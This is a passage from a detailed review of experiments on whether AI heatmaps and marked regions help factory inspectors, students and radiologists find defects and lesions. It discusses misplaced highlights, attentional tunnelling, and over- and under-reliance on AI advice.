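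The factory workers could also check a marked spot more easily than the radiologists could. If the anomaly map highlighted a corner of the board, the worker could look at the same corner of the reference picture and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist had to decide whether a faint shadow was a nodule, a blood vessel or a rib, without an earlier X-ray of the same patient for comparison.

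The anomaly map may also have suited the factory task better than the Grad-CAM heatmap suited the radiology task, because it shows departures from a faultless board, which are very close to what the worker is looking for. The X-ray network came from the CheXlocalize benchmark, where heatmaps did worst on lung lesions.

Senoner and colleagues checked their X-ray heatmaps against those from two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, on the eight images that the AI had flagged. The average correlation was 0.92 with DeepLIFT and 0.63 with layer-wise relevance propagation. This suggests that DeepLIFT would have given the radiologists much the same heatmaps, and layer-wise relevance propagation somewhat different ones. It doesn't show that any of the three methods marked the lesions, since several methods can highlight the same wrong region.

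Answers to a questionnaire after the task fit the idea that the anomaly maps were more convincing. Participants rated the AI's performance relative to their expectations on a scale from 1 to 7. Factory workers' ratings averaged 6.1 with heatmaps and 5.0 without, although the AI had given both groups identical scores. Radiologists' ratings averaged 4.5 with or without heatmaps.

These explanations are all plausible, but the two experiments differed in all these respects, so they can't show which mattered most. One way to find out would be to take the reference picture away from some of the inspectors.

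### How far the results can be trusted

The factory experiment collected 9,600 judgements, but the main analysis gives each participant only one score, so it compares 22 people with 26 others, all from one shift at one site. The workers all judged the same 28 defective boards, and the radiologists all judged the same 7 X-rays with lesions. Different images might have given a different result, especially for the rates at which participants overruled the AI, which depend on only five AI errors in each experiment.

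Senoner and colleagues excluded people who ran out of time or gave implausible answers, following rules they had registered in advance. In the factory, this removed six of the 28 workers with score-only AI, five of them for running out of time, but only two of the 28 with heatmaps. Uneven losses can distort a comparison, but when they included all 56 workers, the benefit of heatmaps was 8.1 points, slightly larger than with the exclusions.

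The radiology result is less robust. The estimated benefit was positive in all eight combinations of the researchers' exclusion rules, ranging from 4.0 to 5.3 points, but in one combination it narrowly missed statistical significance.

Some of the experiment's results come from one-sided tests. When a result goes in the expected direction, a one-sided test gives roughly half the p-value of a two-sided one, so weak results can look stronger than they are. This matters little for the main estimates of the heatmap's benefit, which come from a separate analysis whose p-values, 0.001 for the factory and 0.010 for radiology, match two-sided tests. The factory workers' improvement in overruling errors had a one-sided p-value of 0.007, which doubles to 0.014, still well below the usual limit of 0.05.

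A more serious limitation is that the experts faced no consequences for mistakes. The factory workers received their normal wages and the radiologists a fixed payment, however well they did. Senoner and colleagues consider this realistic for the factory, because inspectors at Siemens don't earn a bonus for each defect either. But a board approved by mistake in the experiment never reached a customer, and no patient was waiting for the result of an X-ray. With real consequences, experts might search more thoroughly without a heatmap, so adding one would help them less. They might also become more reluctant to overrule an AI that had flagged something.

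There are also commercial interests in the result. Netland, the senior researcher, received funding from Siemens but declared no competing interest, and Senoner now heads EthonAI. The researchers registered their hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance, which gave them less freedom to pick a flattering analysis, and they published their code.

The study also doesn't separate images where the heatmap marked the right place from those where it marked the wrong one, so misplaced highlights could have caused some harm that the averages don't show. Other researchers have tested for this harm with photographs of chocolate bars.

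## What happens when the marked region is wrong: the chocolate inspection experiments

An inspector in a chocolate factory checks moulds, trays that each hold dozens of bars, and discards any mould with a faulty bar. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) showed people photographs of such moulds with the output of an AI that sometimes reported a fault correctly but marked the wrong bar.

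### How the experiments worked

Thirty students took part in each of two experiments at Dresden University of Technology. For each mould, they first saw whether the AI had classified the chocolate as "faulty" or "okay". Then a photograph of 81 bars in three rows appeared, and they had five seconds to press a key for either answer. A faulty mould had exactly one fault, about 20 pixels wide in a photograph 1,180 pixels wide.

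In half of the experiment the students saw only the message. In the other half, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the message was "faulty". The researchers used boxes instead of heatmaps because a box doesn't cover the fault and can stay the same size for every fault.

There was no real AI. Müller and colleagues wrote the messages and placed the boxes by hand, since a real classifier would not have produced the mix of errors they needed. In the second experiment, each half had 150 moulds:

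| Situation | Fault present? | AI's message | Red box | Moulds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | Yes | Faulty | On the fault | 70 |
| Misplaced highlight | Yes | Faulty | On an intact bar | 15 |
| Miss | Yes | Okay | None | 15 |
| False alarm | No | Faulty | On an intact bar | 15 |
| Correct rejection | No | Okay | None | 35 |

For every mould that some students saw with a box, others saw the same fault and message without one. The effect of a misplaced box is therefore the difference between how students responded to "faulty" with a box in the wrong place and how they responded to "faulty" with no box. Nobody told the students how often the AI was wrong.

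### Fewer missed faults, concentrated where the box was wrong

| Situation | Errors, message only | Errors, with box | Time, message only | Time, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 32.7% | 1.9% | 3.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Misplaced highlight | 29.3% | 54.1% | 3.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Miss | 43.1% | 50.9% | 3.2 s | 3.0 s |
| False alarm | 9.5% | 6.7% | 4.1 s | 3.1 s |
| Correct rejection | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.7 s | 3.5 s |

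In the second experiment, a box on the fault nearly eliminated errors, while a box on an intact bar nearly doubled them. The other three differences in error rates were not statistically significant.

Over all the moulds, boxes cut the students' error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. The AI's message was wrong on 30 of the 150 moulds, so agreeing with it every time would have given an error rate of 20%. Students who saw only the message did worse than that, while those who also saw boxes did better, much like the Siemens workers in *Explainable AI improves task performance*.

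Each half of the experiment had 100 faulty moulds. At the rates in the table, students missed about 34 of those faults without boxes and 17 with them. About 16 of the 17 faults missed with boxes were among the 30 that no box marked. Without boxes, students missed only about 11 of those 30. The boxes therefore helped students find many more faults overall but made them more likely to miss the unmarked ones.

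Eye tracking showed that students looked at the real fault in 53.6% of trials when the box was misplaced, compared with 74.9% when there was no box. They also searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6. The 21.3-percentage-point drop in looks at the fault was close to the 24.8-point rise in errors, so most of the extra errors probably came from students who never looked at the fault rather than from students who saw it and thought it harmless.

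Their total time per mould hardly changed, because they spent less time outside the box and more time inspecting it. A factory that recorded only inspection speed would not notice that its inspectors were searching the rest of the mould less.

Müller and colleagues think the students found the marked bar intact, concluded that the AI was wrong, and passed the mould without properly searching the rest. That is under-reliance, because the AI's message "faulty" was correct. Someone who ignored the box and believed the message would have made no errors on these moulds.

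The same shortcut works well for false alarms, where the marked bar is also intact but there is no fault elsewhere. Students shown the boxes handled false alarms a second faster and no less accurately. But a false alarm looks the same as a misplaced highlight until someone finds the fault.

Müller and colleagues compare this with classifying photographs of animals. If an AI says "dog" and the heatmap marks the grass, people assume that something is wrong with the AI or the heatmap, not that the picture doesn't show a dog. But a dog is visible at a glance, while checking the other 80 bars takes effort. The students may not have known that a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation, or they may have known but decided that a full search wasn't worth the effort. Training would help if they didn't know, but if the search was too much effort, they would need better marks or a different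 way of using them.

Students' error rates were similar when the highlight was misplaced (54.1%) and when the AI missed the fault (50.9%). Without boxes, they missed 43.1% of faults when the message was "okay" but only about 30% when it was "faulty", evidently because a correct warning kept them searching. A misplaced box cancelled the benefit of that warning. Müller and colleagues conclude that a bad highlight can be worse than none, particularly when the AI's verdicts are likely to be right.

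### The easier first experiment

The first experiment used 90 moulds in each half and found the same pattern with smaller effects.

| | Message only | With box |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, correct detection | 19.3% | 5.0% |
| Errors, misplaced highlight | 17.2% | 27.4% |
| Real fault looked at, misplaced highlight | 85.8% | 75.5% |
| Errors, all moulds | 14.3% | 8.7% |

The first experiment included six types of fault, some much easier to see than others. Students made errors on 4.1% of moulds with air bubbles or nuts but 45.3% of those with fractures. They could also call up a picture of a faultless mould for comparison. For the second experiment, the researchers removed that picture, used only fractures, and copied a single bar into all 81 positions to make the lighting uniform.

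Both the benefit of a correct box and the harm from a misplaced one more than doubled in the harder version, probably because a fault that stands out catches the eye wherever the box is. This makes it harder to decide where to use region marks, since they help most with the faults that people are most likely to miss when the mark is wrong.

### How many boxes can be wrong?

In the second experiment, a correct box prevented 30.8 missed faults per 100 faulty moulds that the AI had flagged, and a misplaced one caused 24.8. If m is the share of these boxes that are misplaced, then:

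change in missed faults per 100 = 24.8m − 30.8(1 − m)

The change is zero when m = 30.8 / (30.8 + 24.8) = 0.554. By this calculation, boxes reduce missed faults when fewer than about 55% of the boxes are misplaced. The first experiment gives a similar threshold, 14.3 / (14.3 + 10.2), or 58%.

In the second experiment, 15 of the 85 boxes on faulty moulds (18%) were misplaced, well below the 55% limit. In the chest X-ray tests by Chapagai and colleagues, which used real heatmaps, Grad-CAM's peak fell outside the radiologists' outline for 42.5% of findings with one network and 61.9% with the other. The comparison is rough, because a heatmap with a misplaced peak may still cover part of the lesion, but a misplacement rate above the limit is possible.

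The calculation also makes the probably false assumption that people would react to each box in the same way however often the boxes were wrong. Müller and colleagues cite earlier studies in which less reliable marks did less good and less harm, presumably because people paid less attention to them. If half the boxes were wrong, inspectors might ignore them all, and the boxes would make little difference.

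A factory or hospital could be well under 55% and still have good reason to reject the boxes, because the break-even point treats all missed faults as equally bad. Suppose that an AI flags 100 faulty metal brackets, 80 with stains and 20 with hairline cracks. The software marks every stain correctly but puts the box in the wrong place for every crack. At the error rates in the second experiment, the results would be:

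| | Missed without boxes | Missed with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Stained brackets (80) | 26 | 2 |
| Cracked brackets (20) | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 32 | 12 |

The boxes prevent about 25 missed stains and the total falls by more than half, but five more cracked brackets leave the factory. The boxes therefore do more harm than good if a missed crack is more than about five times as bad as a missed stain. If a stain leads to a complaint and a crack leads to an accident, the ratio is far higher than five.

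The example is invented, but marks tend to be misplaced more often for certain kinds of fault, such as small or irregular findings on chest X-rays. A hospital would therefore need to know how often marks are misplaced for each disease, especially the dangerous ones, and not only the average.

### Attentional tunnelling

Psychologists call what happened to the students attentional tunnelling, in which a mark draws attention to one place and people miss a target elsewhere. They knew about it long before heatmaps. Müller and colleagues list examples from chest X-rays, endoscopic surgery, military surveillance and luggage screening. In all of them, marks helped people find the marked targets but made them more likely to miss unmarked ones.

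The luggage study by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) compared marks showing the location of a suspicious object with warnings that only indicated that one was present. According to Müller and colleagues, a mark in the wrong place did about as much harm as a missing mark.

The most helpful marks may also be the most likely to make people miss something elsewhere in the image. In a 1993 experiment by Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, full circles around suspected tumours on chest images helped people find tumours inside the marked area more than dashed circles or pairs of bars did, but they also made people worse at finding tumours outside it.

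The mammography evidence comes from *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). Twenty British film readers examined mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. A commercial computer-aided detection (CAD) program had marked suspicious areas with prompts, but the researchers deliberately included many cancers that it had failed to mark. The readers did so badly that the researchers then asked 19 others to read the same mammograms without prompts, to check whether the cases were simply hard.

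| Cancers | Correctly recalled, with prompts | Correctly recalled, without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the cancer (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Prompts only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| No prompts at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

When prompts were misplaced, readers who saw them called back fewer women with cancer for tests than readers without prompts did. The gap was larger for cancers with no prompts. Some of these cancers may have been invisible on the films, but both differences remained statistically significant when Alberdi and colleagues excluded six such cases.

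This is weaker evidence of tunnelling than it appears. The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. Readers with prompts also did nine points worse on correctly marked cancers, where prompts should have helped. That difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that these readers may have been less inclined to recall anyone. The gap for misplaced prompts was only four points larger. The 25-point gap for unmarked cancers is harder to explain by a general reluctance to recall.

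Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took the absence of a prompt as reassurance. The program put about two prompts on an average case, most of them on harmless features, so a case without any seemed likely to be normal. Some readers may have stopped searching early. Others may have noticed something odd and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. The study didn't record eye movements, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations. The chocolate experiments can do so for chocolate inspection, because their eye-tracking recordings show that students looked at the fault less often.

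Readers can also be slow to notice that an aid has got worse. The program missed about two-thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about a third or fewer in the sets the same readers had seen before. Only ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire about the program. Four of those ten thought it had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful.

### What the chocolate experiments leave open

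The students were not trained inspectors, and someone who has checked moulds for years might not trust an empty box. The students also had only five seconds to search 81 bars and faced no consequences for mistakes. In the second experiment, the researchers replaced two people who could hardly see the fractures and one who fell asleep.

The simulated AI was also unusual in that its correct boxes were perfectly centred and it made as many misses as false alarms. Developers usually set real systems to produce more false alarms than misses. The balance between the two affects how people learn to treat a box on an intact bar. In the second experiment, such a box was equally likely to be a false alarm or a misplaced highlight, so passing the mould was the right decision only half the time.

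Two-thirds of the moulds were faulty, far more than in most factories. Suppose instead that 10 moulds in 1,000 are faulty, and that the AI flags all 10 but misplaces one box and also raises 30 false alarms. Inspectors would see 31 boxes on intact bars, and only one of those moulds would have a fault elsewhere. An inspector who passed each mould as soon as the marked bar looked fine would be right 30 times out of 31, and would have little opportunity to learn that the habit is dangerous.

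People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. Kunar also cites work in which incorrect marks did more harm when targets were rare. The chocolate experiments may therefore understate the harm of a misplaced highlight in a factory with few faults.

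False alarms did no harm, probably because faults in these moulds were easy to recognise once found. According to Müller and colleagues, studies of more ambiguous images, where a mark can make something harmless look suspicious, have often found false alarms to be the most damaging kind of error.

### Hiding the mark until after a first look

One possible remedy is to make people search the image before they see any mark. Kunar tested this with 20 students who learned to look for cancers that the researcher had pasted onto real mammograms. 10% of the images had a cancer. Of those, 60% had the red box on the cancer, 20% had it in the wrong place, and 20% had no box.

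When the box appeared together with the mammogram, students missed 29% of the cancers. When they had to answer first, then saw the box and answered again, they missed 21%, with no significant increase in false alarms. The improvement came mainly from images with misplaced boxes. But when the box was right, misses rose from 6% to 11%, perhaps because some students stuck to their first answer.

In another experiment, students could ask to see the box after their first answer, but did so on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the box appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms.

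Kunar recommends showing marks only after a first reading, which American regulators already require for this kind of software. But telling people to read the image first may not be enough. In the study by Alberdi and colleagues, the readers with prompts had been told to do this and still missed many of the cancers the program had failed to mark. Kunar's software enforced the order by withholding the box until students had answered.

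Strong warnings may also help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that a forceful warning about the aid's errors reduced over-reliance, while a milder one had no effect. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, looked at replacing the mark with a written message beside the mammogram, because a mark on the image captures attention and hides some of the tissue. For a chocolate inspector, though, a message without a location would lose the main benefit of the box. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, link the tendency to stop searching too soon to the relevance of the mark, so the marks people have most reason to use may also be the hardest to make safe.

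Even a correctly placed mark can change a decision in ways the software's designers didn't intend. Müller and colleagues describe a follow-up in which the software marked only some of the faults in a mould. A few participants stopped looking for further faults once the software had marked one.

Müller and Knoll, in *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, showed people photographs of faulty chocolate bars and asked whether to keep or discard each one. Heatmaps had no effect on average, but they led people to discard more bars when the fault was large and faint, and fewer when it was small and conspicuous. Both effects appeared only when people relied on the heatmap without looking at the original photograph. This suggests that inspection software should at least make the unmarked image easy to see.

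### How often heatmaps help: 68 studies

Romy Müller, who led the chocolate experiments, also wrote the review of 68 studies of saliency maps. In 47 of those studies, Müller could compare people who saw the maps with people who saw no explanation. Of these, 26 (55%) reported a benefit, 33 (70%) no effect and 14 (30%) harm. The figures add up to more than 47 because one study can report different results for different conditions. They also don't reflect the size of the effects, so a large overall benefit and a small harm in one condition count equally.

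The results depended heavily on the task. In 37 of the 68 studies people judged the AI, in 27 they judged the image, and in four they did both. Heatmaps helped more often with judging the AI than with judging the image, and they helped most consistently when people were looking for bugs and biases.

Heatmaps did not help with every question about an AI, however. In experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022), they helped people learn how an AI told two similar kinds of leaf apart. They didn't help people understand why it confused two similar species of fox, probably because the heatmaps looked almost the same whether the AI was right or wrong.

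The evidence on whether heatmaps help people judge images was mostly discouraging. Heatmaps didn't help people name everyday objects, which they could already do. They also didn't help people estimate ages from photographs of faces, presumably because people already knew to look at the wrinkles and needed to know how many years the wrinkles represented. But people who learned to tell similar categories apart with heatmaps as feedback did better in a later test.

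According to Müller, a heatmap helps when the hard part of a task is knowing where to look. Finding a fracture among 81 bars is such a task, which would explain why a correct box helped so much and a misplaced one did so much harm. The same idea may also explain the review's surprising finding that distorting the heatmaps usually made little difference to people's performance. A mark in the wrong place can't mislead people much if they don't need help knowing where to look.

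Müller's review has the least evidence on the tasks that most resemble inspection. It excluded studies with a simulated AI, so the chocolate experiments are not among its 68 studies. Müller also had to leave out several studies of finding targets in images because they compared working with an AI that drew heatmaps to working without AI. That comparison can't separate the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the AI's answer.

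Only about half of the 68 remaining studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance, and most recruited members of the public to look at ordinary photographs. Just six tested specialists on images from their own field.

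## Doctors reading scans with and without marked regions

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) tested whether marked regions help doctors find bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. The 125 participants came from ten countries. Fifty were radiologists and 75 were novices, meaning medical trainees and doctors from other specialties (Yesil, 2026, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*). *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026.

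### Three readings of the same fifty scans

Each participant read 50 cases in three separate sessions, in random order. In one session they had no AI, in another they saw the AI's prediction, and in the third they saw the prediction with annotations on the scan. They decided whether the patient had a bleed and rated their confidence. When they had AI advice, they also rated how useful it was. The AI was right on 40 of the 50 cases.

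Every participant worked under all three conditions, so chance differences in skill between groups can't distort the comparison, as they could have in the Siemens experiment. The session without AI also shows whether the AI helped the specialists, which Senoner and colleagues could test only for non-experts.

Yesil's summary of the published article gives four estimates for correct advice with annotations. Three compare this advice with no AI, and only the last compares it with the prediction alone.

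| Measure | Compared with | Effect of correct, annotated advice (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a right diagnosis | No AI | 1.84 times as high (1.49 to 2.28) |
| Confidence rating | No AI | 0.15 points higher (0.09 to 0.22) |
| Reading time | No AI | 1.8 s shorter (from 3.8 s shorter to 0.2 s longer) |
| Usefulness rating | Prediction only | 0.12 points higher (0.04 to 0.20) |

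Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A doctor who is right on 80% of scans has odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.84 gives 7.36 to 1, which means being right on 88% of scans. For a doctor who starts at 60%, the same multiplication gives 73%.

That improvement reflects both the marks and the AI's answer. The usefulness ratings do isolate the effect of the marks, and novices in particular preferred the annotated version. Gaube and colleagues also found that annotations reduced under-reliance. This finding must also come from comparing annotated predictions with predictions alone, since doctors can't under-rely on a prediction they haven't been given.

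The annotations didn't clearly save time. Yesil attributes this to doctors having to check the annotated features, which used up whatever time the AI might have saved. A clear scan also has nothing to mark, so the doctor still has to look through all of it.

The preprint's abstract calls the marks "annotations" and doesn't attribute them to an explanation method such as Grad-CAM. If a person drew them, or a detector trained on outlined bleeds produced them, they could be far more accurate than the heatmaps in the CheXlocalize benchmark. So while the trial is good evidence about marked regions in general, it is weak evidence about any particular kind of heatmap.

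The radiologists may also have been fairly junior. The average age of all 125 participants was 28.5, so if the novices averaged 25, the radiologists would have averaged about 34.

### Why rejecting good advice cost more

In this trial, under-reliance on correct advice damaged performance more than over-reliance on wrong advice did. Part of the reason, as in Senoner's experiments, is that the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. On a yes-or-no question, every misjudgement of the advice is an error, so if u is the rate of under-reliance and o the rate of over-reliance, then:

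errors in 50 cases = 40u + 10o

Suppose an AI makes 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, and a doctor rejects 15% of the correct predictions and accepts 40% of the wrong ones. Under-reliance causes 6 errors and over-reliance causes 4, even though the doctor is much worse at rejecting wrong predictions than at accepting correct ones. The total of 10 errors is the same as the AI would make alone. The rate of over-reliance would have to be four times the rate of under-reliance to cause as many errors. It would have to be 19 times as high with an AI that is right 95% of the time, while equal rates would cause equal numbers of errors with an AI that is right half the time.

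The count gives all errors equal weight, although some are more harmful than others in an emergency department. But according to Yesil, the participants often second-guessed correct predictions on difficult cases and missed subtle bleeds as a result, so under-reliance was also causing the more dangerous kind of error.

Gaube and colleagues found that under-reliance on advice was associated with high uncertainty. An unsure doctor has the most to gain from advice but, like the Siemens workers who had only a score, may not know where to look. That would explain why annotated advice helped most on the harder scans that did contain a bleed.

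Almost none of the radiologists Del Gaizo surveyed said they trusted the AI when it contradicted their first impression.

A second experiment helps explain why specialists fail to benefit from good predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave AI predictions to professional radiologists and found no improvement on average. They concluded that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as statistically independent of what they already knew.

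Invented numbers can illustrate the second mistake. Suppose 10% of patients like this one have a lesion, which makes the odds 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow and the AI gives an output, each six times as common in patients with a lesion as in those without. If the two were independent evidence, the odds would rise to 36 to 9, or 80%. But if the AI is only reacting to the same shadow, its output adds no information, so the odds are 6 to 9, or 40%, and a radiologist who assumes independence will be far too confident.

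A marked region could correct this by showing whether the AI is reacting to the shadow the radiologist has already considered or to something else. This is a guess, because Agarwal and colleagues tested predictions and background information about the patient, not marked regions.

The pattern extends beyond radiology. *Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI, spinal X-rays and heart recordings. Participants answered first and then saw the AI's advice, which raised average accuracy by only two percentage points. Under-reliance on the AI was more common and more harmful than over-reliance. Answering first may have contributed to this, since people may be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to, as some of Kunar's students seem to have been.

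### Marks for radiologists and for other doctors

Gaube was also first author on an earlier study of chest X-rays, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023). Radiologists and doctors in internal or emergency medicine received X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, sometimes with the abnormality marked. The researchers labelled some advice as coming from an AI and some as coming from a human, but all of it was correct.

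The marks made the non-radiologists' diagnoses more accurate. The radiologists' improvement was not statistically significant, but they were better at the task to begin with, so they had less room to improve. This difference in significance doesn't prove that the marks affected the two groups differently.

The number of cases was also small. The researchers excluded two of the eight X-rays from the analysis, one because it was normal and had nothing to mark, and the other because a technical fault had removed its annotation. With six X-rays left, changing one answer moves a doctor's score by 17 percentage points.

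Marking regions on the scans changed confidence by no more than about 0.10 points on a seven-point scale, whether the readers were radiologists or other doctors. Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, while the difference for the other doctors was only 0.06 points.

The advice in this study was always right, so a doctor could make a mistake only by failing to follow it. The result is therefore consistent with the head CT trial's finding that marks can reduce under-reliance, at least among doctors who aren't specialists in the task. The study didn't test what happens when a mark supports a wrong diagnosis.

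A randomised study carried out in 2022 had 220 physicians read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI, some of which were wrong. Most of the physicians were radiologists, and the others worked in internal or emergency medicine. Some saw the relevant region marked on the X-ray, while others received an explanation that compared the X-ray with typical images of each diagnosis. The table shows how often the physicians made the right diagnosis.

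| AI's advice | Marked region | Comparison with typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the AI's advice was right, doctors who saw a marked region were 7.5 percentage points more accurate than those who saw typical cases. Both groups did very badly when the advice was wrong, and the marks made little difference. Based on these figures, if an AI gave right advice nine times in ten, doctors' overall accuracy would be 85.9% with marks and 79.4% with typical cases.

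The researchers also measured trust by how quickly doctors sided with the AI or against it. By this measure, doctors trusted advice with a marked region more than advice with typical cases, whether the advice was right or wrong. They also spent less time considering it. Yet the two groups didn't differ significantly in how useful they said the advice was or how confident they said they felt, so the marks seem to have influenced doctors without their noticing.

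Doctors who agree quickly with an AI save time if it is accurate, but this is dangerous if it isn't. A marked region makes the AI's claim feel specific and checkable, and doctors may accept the claim because they could check it, even if they don't. Every participant in this study saw some kind of explanation, so the results can't show whether marking a region is better than giving a prediction with no explanation.

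### When the AI is wrong

Over-reliance looks much more serious in experiments that concentrate on wrong advice than in the head CT trial. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

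| Experience | Graded correctly when suggestion was right | Graded correctly when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results are compatible with those from the head CT trial, because a good AI makes few wrong suggestions. In the table, wrong suggestions lower very experienced readers' accuracy by 36.8 points. If the AI were wrong on 5 images in 100, its wrong suggestions would cause about 1.8 extra errors. Readers would make about the same number by rejecting 2% of the 95 correct suggestions.

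The tasks also differ in how easily a reader can disagree with a suggestion. The boundaries between neighbouring BI-RADS categories are not sharp, so a slightly wrong suggestion can seem reasonable. Disagreeing is easier with a bleed, because it is either present or absent.

Dratsch's readers saw suggestions without marks. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, tested whether heatmaps would help radiologists resist wrong suggestions of this kind. Six breast radiologists in Milan read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first without AI, then with an AI recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap. On 30% of the mammograms, the researchers secretly shifted the AI's recommendation by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports the results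 for the altered cases:

| What the radiologist did | Recommendation only | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice shown before deciding | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Gave up a correct first reading after wrong advice | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

This is the most encouraging result so far for using heatmaps to catch an AI's errors. It conflicts with Senoner's lung-lesion experiment, in which radiologists with heatmaps overruled slightly fewer of the AI's errors than those without. There are good reasons to doubt that the encouraging result would hold in a hospital.

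One limitation is that the researchers created the errors by changing the model's recommendations, rather than using mistakes the model had made. Unless they also computed a new heatmap for the altered category, each heatmap still showed the regions behind the original recommendation and could contradict the false one. For example, a radiologist might read "probably harmless" beside a heatmap that highlighted a suspicious mass. When a model makes a real mistake, its heatmap shows the regions that led to the mistake, which may make it look more plausible.

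The fixed order of the sessions is another limitation. When the heatmaps appeared, the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had already spent a session with an AI that was often wrong. They might have followed bad advice less often in a third session even without heatmaps. The estimated effect also shrinks after statistical adjustment. For advice shown first, the raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.38, but the adjusted ratio was 0.56, where 1 would mean no effect.

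*AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, from AuntMinnieEurope, describes a much less hopeful result, published in *JAMA* by Sarah Jabbour's team. The team showed clinicians predictions from imaging models that were deliberately and systematically biased, which lowered diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. Adding explanations gave little protection, as accuracy still fell by about nine points. With a standard model, predictions and explanations together raised accuracy by more than four points over the baseline.

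### What experience changes

Less experienced readers generally benefit more from correct marks and are misled more often by wrong advice. Novices in the head CT trial valued the annotations most, and in the 2023 X-ray study the clear gain was among doctors who weren't radiologists. In the Milan study, the two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong recommendations they saw before deciding, compared with 30.0% for the two most experienced. Heatmaps reduced the rate for the less experienced pair to 20.0%.

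Experienced readers were misled too. Dratsch's very experienced readers got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong, and the senior radiologists in Milan followed about one altered recommendation in six when they had heatmaps. *Do as AI say* (2021), an earlier chest X-ray experiment by Gaube's group, found that physicians at every level of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice. It made no difference whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a person. Physicians with less expertise in the task were more likely to agree with the advice.

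This is probably because only a specialist can compare the marked spot with thousands of remembered scans. A correct mark can show a beginner a faint bleed they had missed, but a beginner also has less basis for deciding that a marked streak is only an artefact. When hospitals give marked regions to junior doctors on night shifts, those doctors will benefit most on average but will also be least able to recognise a bad mark.

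Specialists can still benefit, as the radiologists in Senoner's experiment did. The comparison between experts and novices also depends on how hard the task is. A radiologist who finds a large pneumothorax without help gains nothing from a mark on it, but may need help with a 6 mm nodule.

### The same explanation can help one clinician and hinder another

Even clinicians with the same job can respond very differently to AI assistance. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and then after adding an explanation that compared the scan with example images.

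The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the AI's estimate. Adding the explanation lowered it to 14.3 days, but that further drop was not statistically significant. Some clinicians did better with the explanation than with the estimate alone, and some did worse.

A small average gain can hide large individual effects. If six clinicians in a hypothetical group of ten improved by five days and the other four got worse by four days, the average gain would be (6 × 5 − 4 × 4) / 10 = 1.4 days, the same as in the study. A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that explanations made little difference, even though they changed every clinician's performance by four or five days.

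Clinicians' own ratings are not a reliable guide to whether an explanation helps them. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work by Nagendran and colleagues, who found no correlation between how useful people said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them. The 220-physician study is consistent with this, since marked regions there changed decisions without changing ratings. The higher usefulness ratings in the head CT trial therefore show that doctors liked the annotations, but not which doctors the annotations helped. To find that out, a department would have to compare each doctor's decisions with and without them.

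It is hard to tell reliably from a few dozen scans whether marked regions help a particular doctor. Suppose a doctor is right on 40 of 50 scans without marks and 43 of 50 with them. A difference of three could easily be luck, and it would take several hundred scans to tell a real gain of that size from chance. Studies with few scans can therefore exaggerate how much doctors differ in their response to the marks, because some of the apparent gains and losses are due to chance.

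### How a weak design flatters heatmaps

The most impressive figures come from the least informative kind of comparison. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists classify 912 CT images as showing cancer or not, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, equivalent to a fall from about 30 errors to about one.

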